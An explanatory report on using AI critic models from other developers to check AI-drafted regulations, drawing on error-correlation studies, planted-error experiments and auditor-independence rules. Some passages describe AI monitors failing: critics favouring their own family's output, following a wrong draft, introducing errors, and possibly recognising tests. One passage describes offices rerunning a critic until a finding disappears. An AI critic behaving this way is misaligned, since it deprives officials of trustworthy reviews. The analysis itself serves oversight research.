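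Models from rival developers fail alike, but the reasons are less well established. Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models from 20 providers in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They suspect that developers' training data, architectures and methods are converging, and that some models learn from the output of others (distillation), but they did not test these causes.

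Tieman and Markou tested a way to choose models by behaviour instead of by brand. They collected pairs of models' answers to the same open-ended prompts and measured shared structure by how much better the answers compressed together than apart, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Pairs whose answers shared less structure also shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten separate tests. When Tieman and Markou used the measure to pick panels of five models, majority votes were wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for other equally capable panels. The gain is small, but the method needs no answer key, and an office could apply it to any model whose output it can see.

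### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers had a similar hope long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. If the versions fail independently, three fairly reliable programs make one extremely reliable system. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

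Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more test cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

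Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when arithmetic precision is limited. Working at different universities did not prevent shared faults, since all those found in the first analysis involved programs from both.

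The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis wrote that the numbers measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that the UCLA group had never tested for statistical independence. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later ran 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that engineers could not simply assume independence, and that no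 experiment could establish it at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software.

Knight and Leveson seem to have been right in this argument, but their claim was narrow, and they never said that separate versions were useless. In their own data, a single program failed on 0.07% of cases on average, while a vote among three failed on 0.004%, a reduction of more than 90%.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI by giving the 1986 specification to five coding tools running 23 models. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%) failed on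 exactly the same cases. Using a different tool, which mostly meant using a different developer's model, made identical failures only slightly less common.

The most common fault, found in many programs, was drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which the specification called for. Ron and colleagues traced other failures to an ambiguity in the specification. The same can happen in official drafting. If a statute is unclear about which firms it covers, the drafting model and the critic may both misread it in the same way, even if different companies trained them. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A critic from a different developer doesn't vote, but it probably also helps, though much less than it would if its mistakes were independent of the drafting model's.

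### Disagreement without an error

These experiments all had a right answer, or a reference that the researchers treated as one. Much of a regulation has no right answer, so models from different developers can disagree about it without any of them being wrong. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several commercial models the same detailed instructions for scoring AI policies on five dimensions, including national security, civil rights and competition. They used 91 policies, then checked the pattern on 883 more documents.

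One of the texts was the Biden administration's rule, since revoked, on which countries could obtain advanced American AI. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all read it as a national security document. Under the detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also picked out its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audit provisions, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control. Grok tended to put more than 70% of its weight on a single dimension. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise several goals in one policy. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, behaved more like Grok.

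Carvão and colleagues could not say whether training data, later tuning or the companies' hidden instructions caused the differences, and they warn that an update could change any model's behaviour. An office that kept the same critic for two years might therefore start to get different objections from it.

A critic from another developer is likely to return some findings of this kind to the official with the 200-page regulation. It might object that the rule gives too little weight to competition, when the drafting model had given more to security. The official can check a date against the statute but has no document that determines how much competition should count. Staff who treat the objection as an error and "correct" the draft would let the choice of vendor change the policy.

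## Does a critic from another developer catch more errors?

A critic from another developer often catches errors that the drafting model misses when reviewing its own work in a fresh session, but experiments have rarely shown whether it does so because it is different or because it is better. Studies of correlated errors mostly compare answers that models gave separately. A direct test gives models work with known faults and counts how many they find or fix. Researchers have done this with code, technical tutorials and exam-style questions, but not with official drafts.

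### A fresh session of the same model

The easiest way to separate the critic from the drafter is to run the critique in a fresh session of the same model. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks, all in Korean. It then planted 150 errors, five in each text: one factual error, one contradiction, one thing that would fail in practice, one passage that readers could misunderstand and one omission. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays. Another credited OpenAI with a technical standard that Anthropic had created.

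Claude then reviewed every text three times under each of four arrangements.

| Where the review took place | What the critic had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Drafting session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session | The text and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Drafting session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

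F1 combines precision and recall into one score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Say a critic returns ten findings on a text with five planted errors, and two of the findings match. Its precision is 20%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is about 27%. A critic cannot raise its F1 much by listing everything that looks suspicious, because its precision would fall. (Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged, so the table does not fit the formula exactly.)

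The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. But Song had run the significance tests only on the first of the three rounds, which was the only one where the fresh session came first. Its F1 was 37.2% in that round and 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. Song also found that in one round of reviews from the drafting session, 92% of the fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output. That round also had the lowest score of the drafting session's three. Without it, the drafting session's average was only 1.5 points below the fresh session's, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.26).

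A review in a fresh session was better than a second review in the drafting session, the only result that remained significant after correction for multiple tests (corrected p = 0.004). An office that wants the drafting model to review a document twice should therefore probably open a new session for the second review. It is still unclear whether a new session improves on a single review.

An experiment by Ken Tsui, which Song cites, gave good reason to expect a bigger effect. In it, 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they appeared as somebody else's text. The language of the reviews may have hidden some of the benefit. Claude reviewed in Korean in the drafting session and in English in the fresh one, and the program that matched findings to planted errors compared them with Korean descriptions, so it could have missed correct findings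 in English. But Claude may also review better in English, so it is unclear whether the language difference made the benefit look smaller or larger.

Song also had fresh sessions review the paper itself. One found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that contradicted the tables, but missed that seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. A later session caught those. This is only an anecdote, but an official draft with many citations could easily have the same fault.

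### Critics from OpenAI and Google

In the sequel, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 texts to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of them reviewed every text three times with the text alone and three times with the original request as well. Together with the four earlier arrangements, that made 900 reviews. These are the results for the critics that received only the text:

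| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.4 did best, and adding the original request barely changed its F1 (32.3%). With or without the request, its score did not differ significantly from that of Claude in a fresh session. The two critics may still not be equally good, since an experiment with 30 texts could miss a modest difference. GPT-5.4 found noticeably more of the planted errors, but with slightly lower precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer than the drafting model did.

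All of these critics were weak. The best one missed three in five of the planted errors, and more than two thirds of its findings matched no planted error. The precision figures are somewhat too low, though, because the scoring counted correct reports of faults Song had not planted as false positives.

The scores also don't show which errors each critic found. In the first round, Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh sessions of Claude together found 64, or 42.7%. One review from each model therefore caught 14 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews from Claude, the drafting model (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

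That is a real gain, but it falls short of what two independent critics would achieve. If GPT-5.4's chance of finding an error had nothing to do with whether Claude found it, the expected total would be

$$150 \times \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{56}{150}\right)\left(1 - \frac{64}{150}\right)\right] \approx 96$$

Independent critics would have found about 24 errors in common instead of 35, and missed about 54 in common instead of 65. Some of the extra overlap must come from differences in how hard the errors were to find, because any critic can easily find an obvious one. Whatever the cause, an office that multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate how many errors both critics missed.

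A comparison with two reviews by GPT-5.4 weakens the case for mixing developers. On the 29 texts where every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The gain of 4.1 points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Much of the mixed pair's 14-point advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from adding a better critic, rather than one from another developer. When Song added a third critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of errors found rose only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

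Mixing models seemed to widen the range of errors found. On average, two fresh sessions of Claude shared 52% of the errors that either found, while Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46%. But overlap also falls when one critic finds more errors than the other, so these figures are only suggestive.

### Code and documents

The advantage of an outside critic depended heavily on the kind of text. This table gives the F1 scores by category:

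| Critic | Code | Tutorials | Scripts for talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 40.7% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4, text only | 29.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4, text and request | 37.2% | 42.1% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text only | 23.4% | 38.1% | 25.6% |

On code, Claude beat every outside critic, mainly because fewer of its findings were false. On tutorials, the six arrangements with an outside critic scored between 30.1% and 42.1%, while the four with Claude scored between 17.4% and 24.5%. Even the cheap Gemini model did better than the drafting model on tutorials, so it is hard to attribute the result to capability alone.

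A regulation is more like a tutorial than a piece of code, so this is probably the most encouraging finding for cross-developer review of official drafts. But it rests on ten tutorials about software, and Song did not test the category differences for significance. Outside critics also didn't help much with omissions. GPT-5.4 found 21% of them when it had the original request, compared with 19% for Claude in a fresh session. The gap was larger for contradictions (53% to 37%). A critic from a second developer may therefore not help much when a regulation fails to answer an important public comment.

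Song found a similar pattern in a small test with 12 news articles that PolitiFact had fact-checked. Over three reviews of each article, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the 43 known errors and Claude found 55.8%. No critic's precision was above 15.5%, so at least five findings in six were false.

Outside critics also introduced false findings. A keyword search linked about 9% of their false positives to gaps in the critic's knowledge, and most of these were complaints that some feature or tool associated with Claude did not exist. A critic whose training ended before Congress amended a statute might similarly object to a correct citation. The critics' severity labels did little to separate real faults from false ones, since they marked 70% of the real ones and 55% of the false ones as major or critical.

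### How far the planted errors can be trusted

Song worked alone, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the texts, planted the errors and reviewed its own drafts. The records of those reviews contain no raw output, so nobody can check them fully, even with the suspect round excluded. GPT-5.4 ran in a coding tool that could read files on the computer, and Song didn't record which folder it had access to. None of its findings mention the answer key, but it could still have had access to it.

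The headline comparison also came from Claude's best round, in which it found 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the next two. But the mixed pair still found more errors when Song combined the other rounds. Mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

The matching program is a bigger worry. It could credit a critic for pointing at the right line with the wrong complaint. In the first round, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, while most of the outside critics' reviews were in Korean like the answer key, so the program may have undercounted what Claude found. Song checked none of the matches by hand. In a further check on older error-detection results, with models from early 2024, a pair of reviews from different models scored only 0.5 points higher than two reviews from the same model, a difference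 that could be due to chance.

### When the critic rewrites the draft

Song's critics reported faults, but many commercial tools have the critic write a corrected version instead. A false finding on a list wastes some of the official's time but leaves the draft unchanged, whereas a false correction goes straight into the document, and the official may never see it without comparing the two versions. A critic that rewrites the draft also becomes a second author, whose text nobody has reviewed.

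Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured both the errors a critic fixed and the errors it introduced. They gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model wrote a program, and a critic, which could not run code, read the problem and the program and returned a final version. The researchers then used hidden tests to check whether the final program worked.

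| Drafting model | Critic | Problems solved | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 (71.6%) | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 106 (91.4%) | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
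| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |

Claude's review raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's programs by 18.1 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's review lowered the pass rate of Claude's programs by 8.6 points. Both changes were statistically significant, but the difference between the two resulting pass rates (89.7% and 82.8%) was not.

GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own work, and having another developer's model do the review instead added only 5.2 more. The other model's review cost about $1.40 for each additional problem solved, compared with $0.95 for GPT-5.5's self-review. The best arrangement with a review only matched Claude working alone. An office with access to both models would have done better to draft with Claude and skip the review, at least for problems like these.

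Xiang and colleagues read some of the programs to see what had gone wrong. In one, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working method for finding a running median with one that failed. Claude's reviews more often kept the structure and fixed a single flaw, though the team did not count how often either happened. The team's instructions may have encouraged rewriting, because the critic always had to return a complete program and was never asked to decide first whether to change anything. In a regulation, the same tendency might lead a critic to rewrite a correct definition and cause errors in the sections that depend on it.

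Newer models still struggle to judge code they cannot test. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) of Amazon had recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, accept or reject finished code without knowing who wrote it. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time. A simple outside check was more useful in another part of the study, where coding agents worked through series of 20 linked requests. Telling the agents after each failed request that hidden tests had failed, and letting them try one repair, raised the share of series they completed from 51% to 59%.

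### Following the draft into error

In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) argue more generally against judging review by how much it improves the draft. If a strong critic rewrites a weak model's answer, the result will usually be better than the draft, but the critic might have done even better by itself. They call this improvement "capability transfer" and use "verification" only when the result is more accurate than either model alone.

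Researchers tested 48 pairs of models on mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning, with each model in a pair reviewing the other. The final answers were significantly more accurate than the stronger model's own in only nine of the 96 combinations. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics, the final answers were 33.2 points more accurate than Llama's drafts but 6.4 points less accurate than Qwen's own answers.

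The critics followed the draft too readily. Zhang and Shrestha looked at questions that the critic answered correctly alone but the drafting model got wrong. After reading the wrong draft, a stronger critic gave the right final answer only 40% of the time, and a weaker critic 17%. One question asked how many whole numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the prime numbers up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama listed the primes only as far as 29 and answered 10. Qwen answered 11 when it worked alone. When it reviewed Llama's answer, it wrote down the correct limit of 31 but copied the list that stopped at 29 and also answered 10.

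A simple program that chose between two models' independent answers was 2.7 to 4.2 points more accurate than having one model review the other's draft, and it was cheaper. For the 200-page regulation, an office could ask another developer's model which firms the statute covers before showing it the draft, then compare the two answers. The office would have to ask in a separate session. Zhang and Shrestha also tried having the critic commit to its own answer first, but the draft was already in its input, so that answer was not independent.

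The models in this experiment were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and they worked without extended reasoning. The critics also had to answer a short question. A critic that only lists faults might be less likely to follow the draft, but nobody has compared the two.

### Critics that accept or reject

The largest study of different model pairings, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), found a clear advantage for critics from other model families. It used 37 models and nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge. The critics only judged each answer correct or incorrect, without listing faults or rewriting anything.

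To measure how useful a critic was, Lu and colleagues imagined that the answering model kept trying until the critic accepted an answer. The improvement this would bring is the verifier gain:

$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{share of all answers that are right}$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a critic accepts 54 of those and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 82% are right, a gain of 22 points. If a more lenient critic accepts the same 54 right answers but 24 wrong ones, 69% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of only 9 points. In a test with 12 of the models, this gain was a good predictor of the improvement from actual repeated attempts.

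Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and usually largest when they checked answers from other families. Stronger models gained more from checking other families' answers but no more from checking their own. As a model's accuracy rose, it became more likely to accept wrong answers from itself and other models in its family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

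Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models already check their work as they write it. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already corrected the mistakes it can recognise has little to find on a second pass, but it may still recognise mistakes in another family's answers. Critics were also more likely to accept wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking, which fits the evidence on self-preference and correlated errors.

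However, part of the pattern may come from how the averages are calculated. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points from checking its own answers. Its average gain for other families includes many weaker models, which make more mistakes and probably more obvious ones. A strong critic would therefore show larger gains across families even if it judged every family equally well.

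Models from different "families" may also be less separate than an office might want. Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as two families, although Alibaba trained both. They also put the versions of a model before and after its final training in different families, and their DeepSeek models were versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further. An office can therefore get some of the benefit they attribute to a different family without using a different developer.

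Critics helped most with mathematics and logic, where checking a solution can be easier than finding it. They helped less with factual recall, where checking takes the same knowledge as answering. A critic should therefore be better at noticing that a regulation's cost table doesn't add up than that its employee threshold is wrong, unless it can check the threshold against the statute.

### Microsoft's Critique and Council

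Microsoft already sells cross-developer review. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, announced Critique, a feature of the company's research tool. Claude checks the sources, completeness and citations of GPT's report, then rewrites it into what the post calls an "enhanced report". Microsoft expects to later offer a version in which GPT critiques Claude's reports, according to The Standard's *Microsoft unveils AI upgrades rolls out Copilot Cowork to early access customers*.

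Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten subject areas. It scored 7.0 points higher than the best rival system in the paper that introduced the test, a Perplexity product running on Claude Opus 4.6. This is very weak evidence that a second developer helps. The two products also use different search tools, instructions and drafting models, so Critique might have scored higher even without a reviewer.

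The post also compares Critique with Microsoft's own tool running on a single model, which removes most of those differences. Critique scored 3.33 points higher for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. But it added both a second pass and a second developer's model, and Xiang and colleagues' results show how much a second pass can do by itself. Separating the two effects would require a version in which GPT reviewed GPT's reports, and Microsoft reported none. The judge was also a GPT model, GPT-5.2, so self-preference may have raised the scores of GPT-drafted reports relative to those from rival systems.

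Council works more like the independent answers in Zhang and Shrestha's experiment. GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question, and another model summarises where they agree and differ. Microsoft says the user can read both reports and choose one or combine them. An official would have twice as much to read, but neither model would have seen the other's mistakes before writing. The announcement includes no test results for Council. Both features started in an early-access programme, and Microsoft's *Critique in Researcher* (2026) still listed Critique as in development in August.

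### A better critic or a different one

These studies seem to disagree about whether a critic from another developer helps, but most of them changed the critic's ability along with its developer. For example, GPT-5.4 had a different developer from Claude Opus 4.6 but was also a strong critic. Claude Opus 4.7 was a much better programmer than GPT-5.5, in addition to having a different developer.

The two can be separated if each of two models drafts and each reviews both sets of drafts. Xiang and colleagues' experiment has that design, although they did not use it for this purpose. Averaging the two cross-developer arrangements, and then the two same-model arrangements, gives each model one turn as author and one as critic in each average. If ability as an author and ability as a critic simply add up, they cancel out in the comparison:

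$$\frac{104 + 96}{2} - \frac{98 + 106}{2} = 100 - 102 = -2 \text{ problems out of 116}$$

Overall, the cross-developer pairs did no better than the same-model pairs. GPT-5.5's programs solved six more problems with Claude as the critic than with GPT-5.5, while Claude's programs solved ten fewer with GPT-5.5 as the critic than with Claude. Claude, the stronger critic, produced the better result in both cases. With only 116 problems, the test could have missed a modest benefit from using another developer's critic, and Claude's programs left little room for any critic to improve them.

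*PROVE* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Four models answered questions about medical images and then checked answers for errors. The score was the chance that the checker would find a wrong answer more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. It was 0.726 when the models checked their own answers and 0.821 when GPT-5.4 was an outside checker. Much of that gap probably reflects ability, since GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 even on its own answers and the other three scored about 0.65 on theirs. But each of the four models did worst on its own answers. For GPT-5.4, this could be because the strongest model's mistakes are the hardest to see. That doesn't explain the result for the weaker models, which apparently did better because they were checking a different model's answers.

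*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, on all seven tests, a panel of models from other families chose better among DeepSeek-V3.2's answers than DeepSeek did. The panel had several members and DeepSeek judged alone, so the advantage could come from the panel's size as much as from its members' origin.

An office that must choose a critic now should put ability first. In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash came from another developer but found fewer of the planted errors than the model that had written the texts. Between critics of similar ability, the results on tutorials and medical images favour the one from another developer, though neither experiment involved a document that an official would sign.

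## Which auditor-independence rules carry over to a critic model?

A capable critic model from another developer may still work for the office that wrote the draft, which can narrow the critic's task or discard its findings. Financial auditors are in a similar position, because the company whose accounts they check usually pays them and often has a large say in choosing them. Regulators have therefore written detailed rules to keep them independent. The rules against auditing one's own work and against putting pressure on the auditor carry over well to a critic model. The rules about money and personal ties apply to the vendors and offices around the model, since the model itself has neither. A trial in India produced strong evidence that one package of reforms improved audits, but studies of audit-firm rotation and limits on non-audit services have had mixed results.

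### Two sets of rules

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets the independence rules for auditors of listed companies. Under its Rule 2-01, the SEC first considers whether a relationship or service

- creates a mutual or conflicting interest between the auditor and the client
- puts the auditor in the position of auditing its own work
- makes the auditor act as the client's management or employee
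- makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

Under the general test behind these four principles, an auditor is not independent if it is incapable of objective and impartial judgment, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it is incapable of this. The rule also lists specific prohibitions, such as a ban on an audit firm owning any shares in a company it audits.

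An auditor can avoid everything on that list and still fail the general test of independence. In *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* (2022), the SEC's accounting staff complained that some firms treated the prohibitions as a checklist and ignored the general test. An agency would make the same mistake if its only requirement were that the critic come from "a different vendor".

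The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, publishes the government auditing standards known as the Yellow Book. GAO tells auditors to look for seven kinds of threat to their independence, and all seven have some counterpart for a critic of the 200-page regulation.

| Threat | One of GAO's examples | Counterpart for a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor depends heavily on income from the audited body | The critic's vendor also sells the office its drafting model |
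| Self-review | The auditor prepared the data behind the records it is auditing | The critic wrote the draft, or the summary of public comments behind it |
| Bias | The auditor has strong preconceptions about a programme's objectives | The critic habitually puts security ahead of competition |
| Familiarity | Senior auditors have a long association with the audited body | The critic goes easier on text that resembles its own |
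| Undue influence | Someone threatens to replace the auditor over a disagreement | The office reruns or rewords the critic until the draft passes |
| Management participation | The auditor writes the plan for correcting the faults it found | The critic rewrites the draft |
| Structural | The audit unit reports to the managers it audits | The critic's findings go to the office that wrote the draft |

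Auditors who find a threat to their independence have to judge how serious it is, both on its own and combined with any other threats, and apply safeguards until it falls to an acceptable level. They might have another audit organisation redo part of the work, or remove someone with a conflict of interest from the team. But the SEC's staff maintain that no safeguard can cure a violation of the SEC's rule.

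For critics, the difference between the SEC's and GAO's approaches matters most when an office has only one approved model. Under the SEC's approach, that model could never review its own draft, but under GAO's it could do so in a fresh session if, for example, a person or another agency's model rechecked the riskiest sections. GAO's approach seems to fit better because a model's review of its own work is sometimes useful, as Xiang and colleagues found with GPT-5.5's code.

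Applying either set of rules also requires deciding who the client is. In an audit, the client is the organisation responsible for the accounts, so here it is the office responsible for the draft. The drafting model's developer is more like a bookkeeping firm that the client hired. GAO requires auditors to be independent of the body responsible for the subject of an audit, but not of the body that requested the audit. So the official who has to approve the regulation can commission the critic without compromising its independence, provided the official did not also oversee the drafting.

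### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors must be independent in fact, meaning that nothing compromises their judgment, and in appearance, meaning that an informed outsider would have no good reason to think their judgment is compromised. GAO calls the first "independence of mind". Regulators can't observe an auditor's mind, so they restrict what they can observe, such as shareholdings, jobs and family ties.

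An office can test a model's independence in fact much more directly than a human auditor's. It could plant the same faults in 50 drafts written by models from the critic's own family and 50 written by models from another family. If the critic found 45% of the faults in the first set and 60% in the second, it would be favouring its own family, regardless of who had signed the contracts. Human auditors would object to such a test and would probably behave differently if they knew about it. Some models may also recognise a test, but an office can at least run the critic on hundreds of documents and mix the planted faults into ordinary work.

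Even a critic that tests well may not appear independent. If the office that wrote the regulation runs the critic itself and announces only that the draft passed, a lawyer for the small firms subject to the rule can't tell whether the critic was impartial. The outsider in GAO's test also has enough skill and knowledge to evaluate the auditor's judgments. Such a person would know that models from different vendors can make nearly identical mistakes, so the use of two vendors would not reassure them. They would want to know which models the office used, what instructions the critic received and how many times it ran.

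### Reviewing one's own work

The rule against self-review carries over most directly. GAO treats all offices of an audit organisation, and all entities under common control, as a single auditor. Under a similar rule for critics, a new session of the drafting model, a smaller version of it and any other model from the same developer would count as the same reviewer.

The experiments support only part of that rule. Models' preference for their own family's output is a reason to treat a whole family as one reviewer. But an office that can't buy from a second developer can still gain something by using another model from the same family as the critic, because it makes some different mistakes from the drafting model.

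GAO's example about prepared data illustrates a problem that a rule requiring a different developer would miss. An office might use GPT to write a regulation and Claude to summarise the public comments on it, then ask Claude to find faults in the section that answers those comments. Claude would be checking conclusions that rest on its own summary, even though it comes from a different developer and wrote none of the draft.

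A critic that rewrites part of a draft will be reviewing its own work the next time it checks that part. GAO lists preparing management's corrective action plan as a threat to auditor independence because the auditor then helps run what it audits. An office that wants suggested corrections can ask the critic for a separate list and leave the changes to the drafting staff.

### Whose interest?

The self-interest threat applies much more to the vendor than to the model. A model earns no fee and has no job to lose if the agency dislikes its findings. A vendor, however, might earn $2 million a year from selling an agency a drafting tool and $50,000 from selling it a critic. If the critic keeps finding serious faults in the drafts, the agency may stop buying the drafting tool. The vendor controls the critic's training, hidden instructions and default settings, so it could make the critic more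 lenient without telling anyone. This possibility is a reason for caution, though it isn't evidence that any vendor has done so.

A rival vendor that hopes to win the drafting contract has the opposite incentive, because it gains from listing many faults in its competitor's work, including trivial ones. The official would notice low precision in the critiques. The SEC's first principle covers this case too, because it refers to a "mutual or conflicting interest". Federal conflict-of-interest rules for contractors apply to some of these situations.

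Copying the financial rules word for word would exclude some useful pairs of drafting and critic models. Under Rule 2-01, an auditor loses its independence if the client has a direct investment in the audit firm. Google has invested in Anthropic, so if the rule treated the drafting model's developer as the client, Claude could not review a draft written by Gemini. The investment may make Claude appear less independent, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it affects which errors Claude can find. An agency could reasonably require disclosure of such links and ban only pairs in which one company controls both models.

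### Bias without a motive

Self-preference is hard to place among GAO's threats to independence. It resembles favouritism but involves no friendship, and it is a statistical tendency that appears over many judgments and may be absent from any one of them.

This makes some of the usual safeguards useless. If a partner's sister works for the client, an audit firm can send a colleague instead. But if an office replaces one session of a model with another, the new session has the same weights and therefore the same tendency. GAO also suggests having an auditor from outside the team review the work, but a second session of the critic is a poor substitute because it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Penalties don't work either. The SEC can fine an accounting firm, and fear of a fine may keep other firms honest, but a threat won't make a critic notice a missing definition.

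An office can measure a stable statistical bias and work around it. If tests show that a critic tends to miss faults in cost tables written by models from its own family, staff can check those tables by hand. The office has to repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the model.

GAO's bias threat covers political and ideological convictions, and models show similar biases when they interpret policy, as Carvão and colleagues found with Grok and ChatGPT. Since no neutral model exists to replace a biased one, the office can ask the critic to list policy objections separately from errors of fact and law, so that staff don't treat a preference as a correction.

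### Rerunning the critic until it passes

Undue influence is the threat to independence that an office can create most easily. GAO's examples include interfering with the choice of audit procedures, setting unreasonable deadlines, cutting the work to save money and threatening to replace the auditor over a disagreement. Pressuring a human auditor in these ways takes some effort, and the auditor may complain, whereas someone can influence a critic model's review by rerunning it or adding "focus on significant issues only" to the instructions.

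Rerunning works because a model's output varies. Suppose the regulation contains a clause that exceeds the agency's legal power, and the critic reports it in 80% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs leaves it out is

$$P(\text{at least one run without the finding}) = 1 - 0.8^k$$

The chance that at least one report omits the clause is 20% for one run, 67% for five and 89% for ten. An office that keeps only the most favourable of ten reports will probably have one that doesn't mention the clause. Real critics can vary a good deal between runs, as Claude did in Song's experiment.

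But the same reruns help the official if the office has to keep every finding. With two independent runs, the chance that both miss the clause is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Real runs are not fully independent, so the gain will be smaller. An office may also have an honest reason to try again, because better instructions might reduce false findings. So recording every run and its instructions, and giving the official all the findings, makes more sense than banning reruns.

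Companies have long changed auditors to get a more favourable report, a practice accountants call opinion shopping. Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors, which suggests that the shopping worked. US listed companies that change auditors must announce the change and disclose recent disagreements with the old auditor. A similar rule for critics would require an office to tell the approving official when it had replaced a critic or changed the critic's instructions partway through a review.

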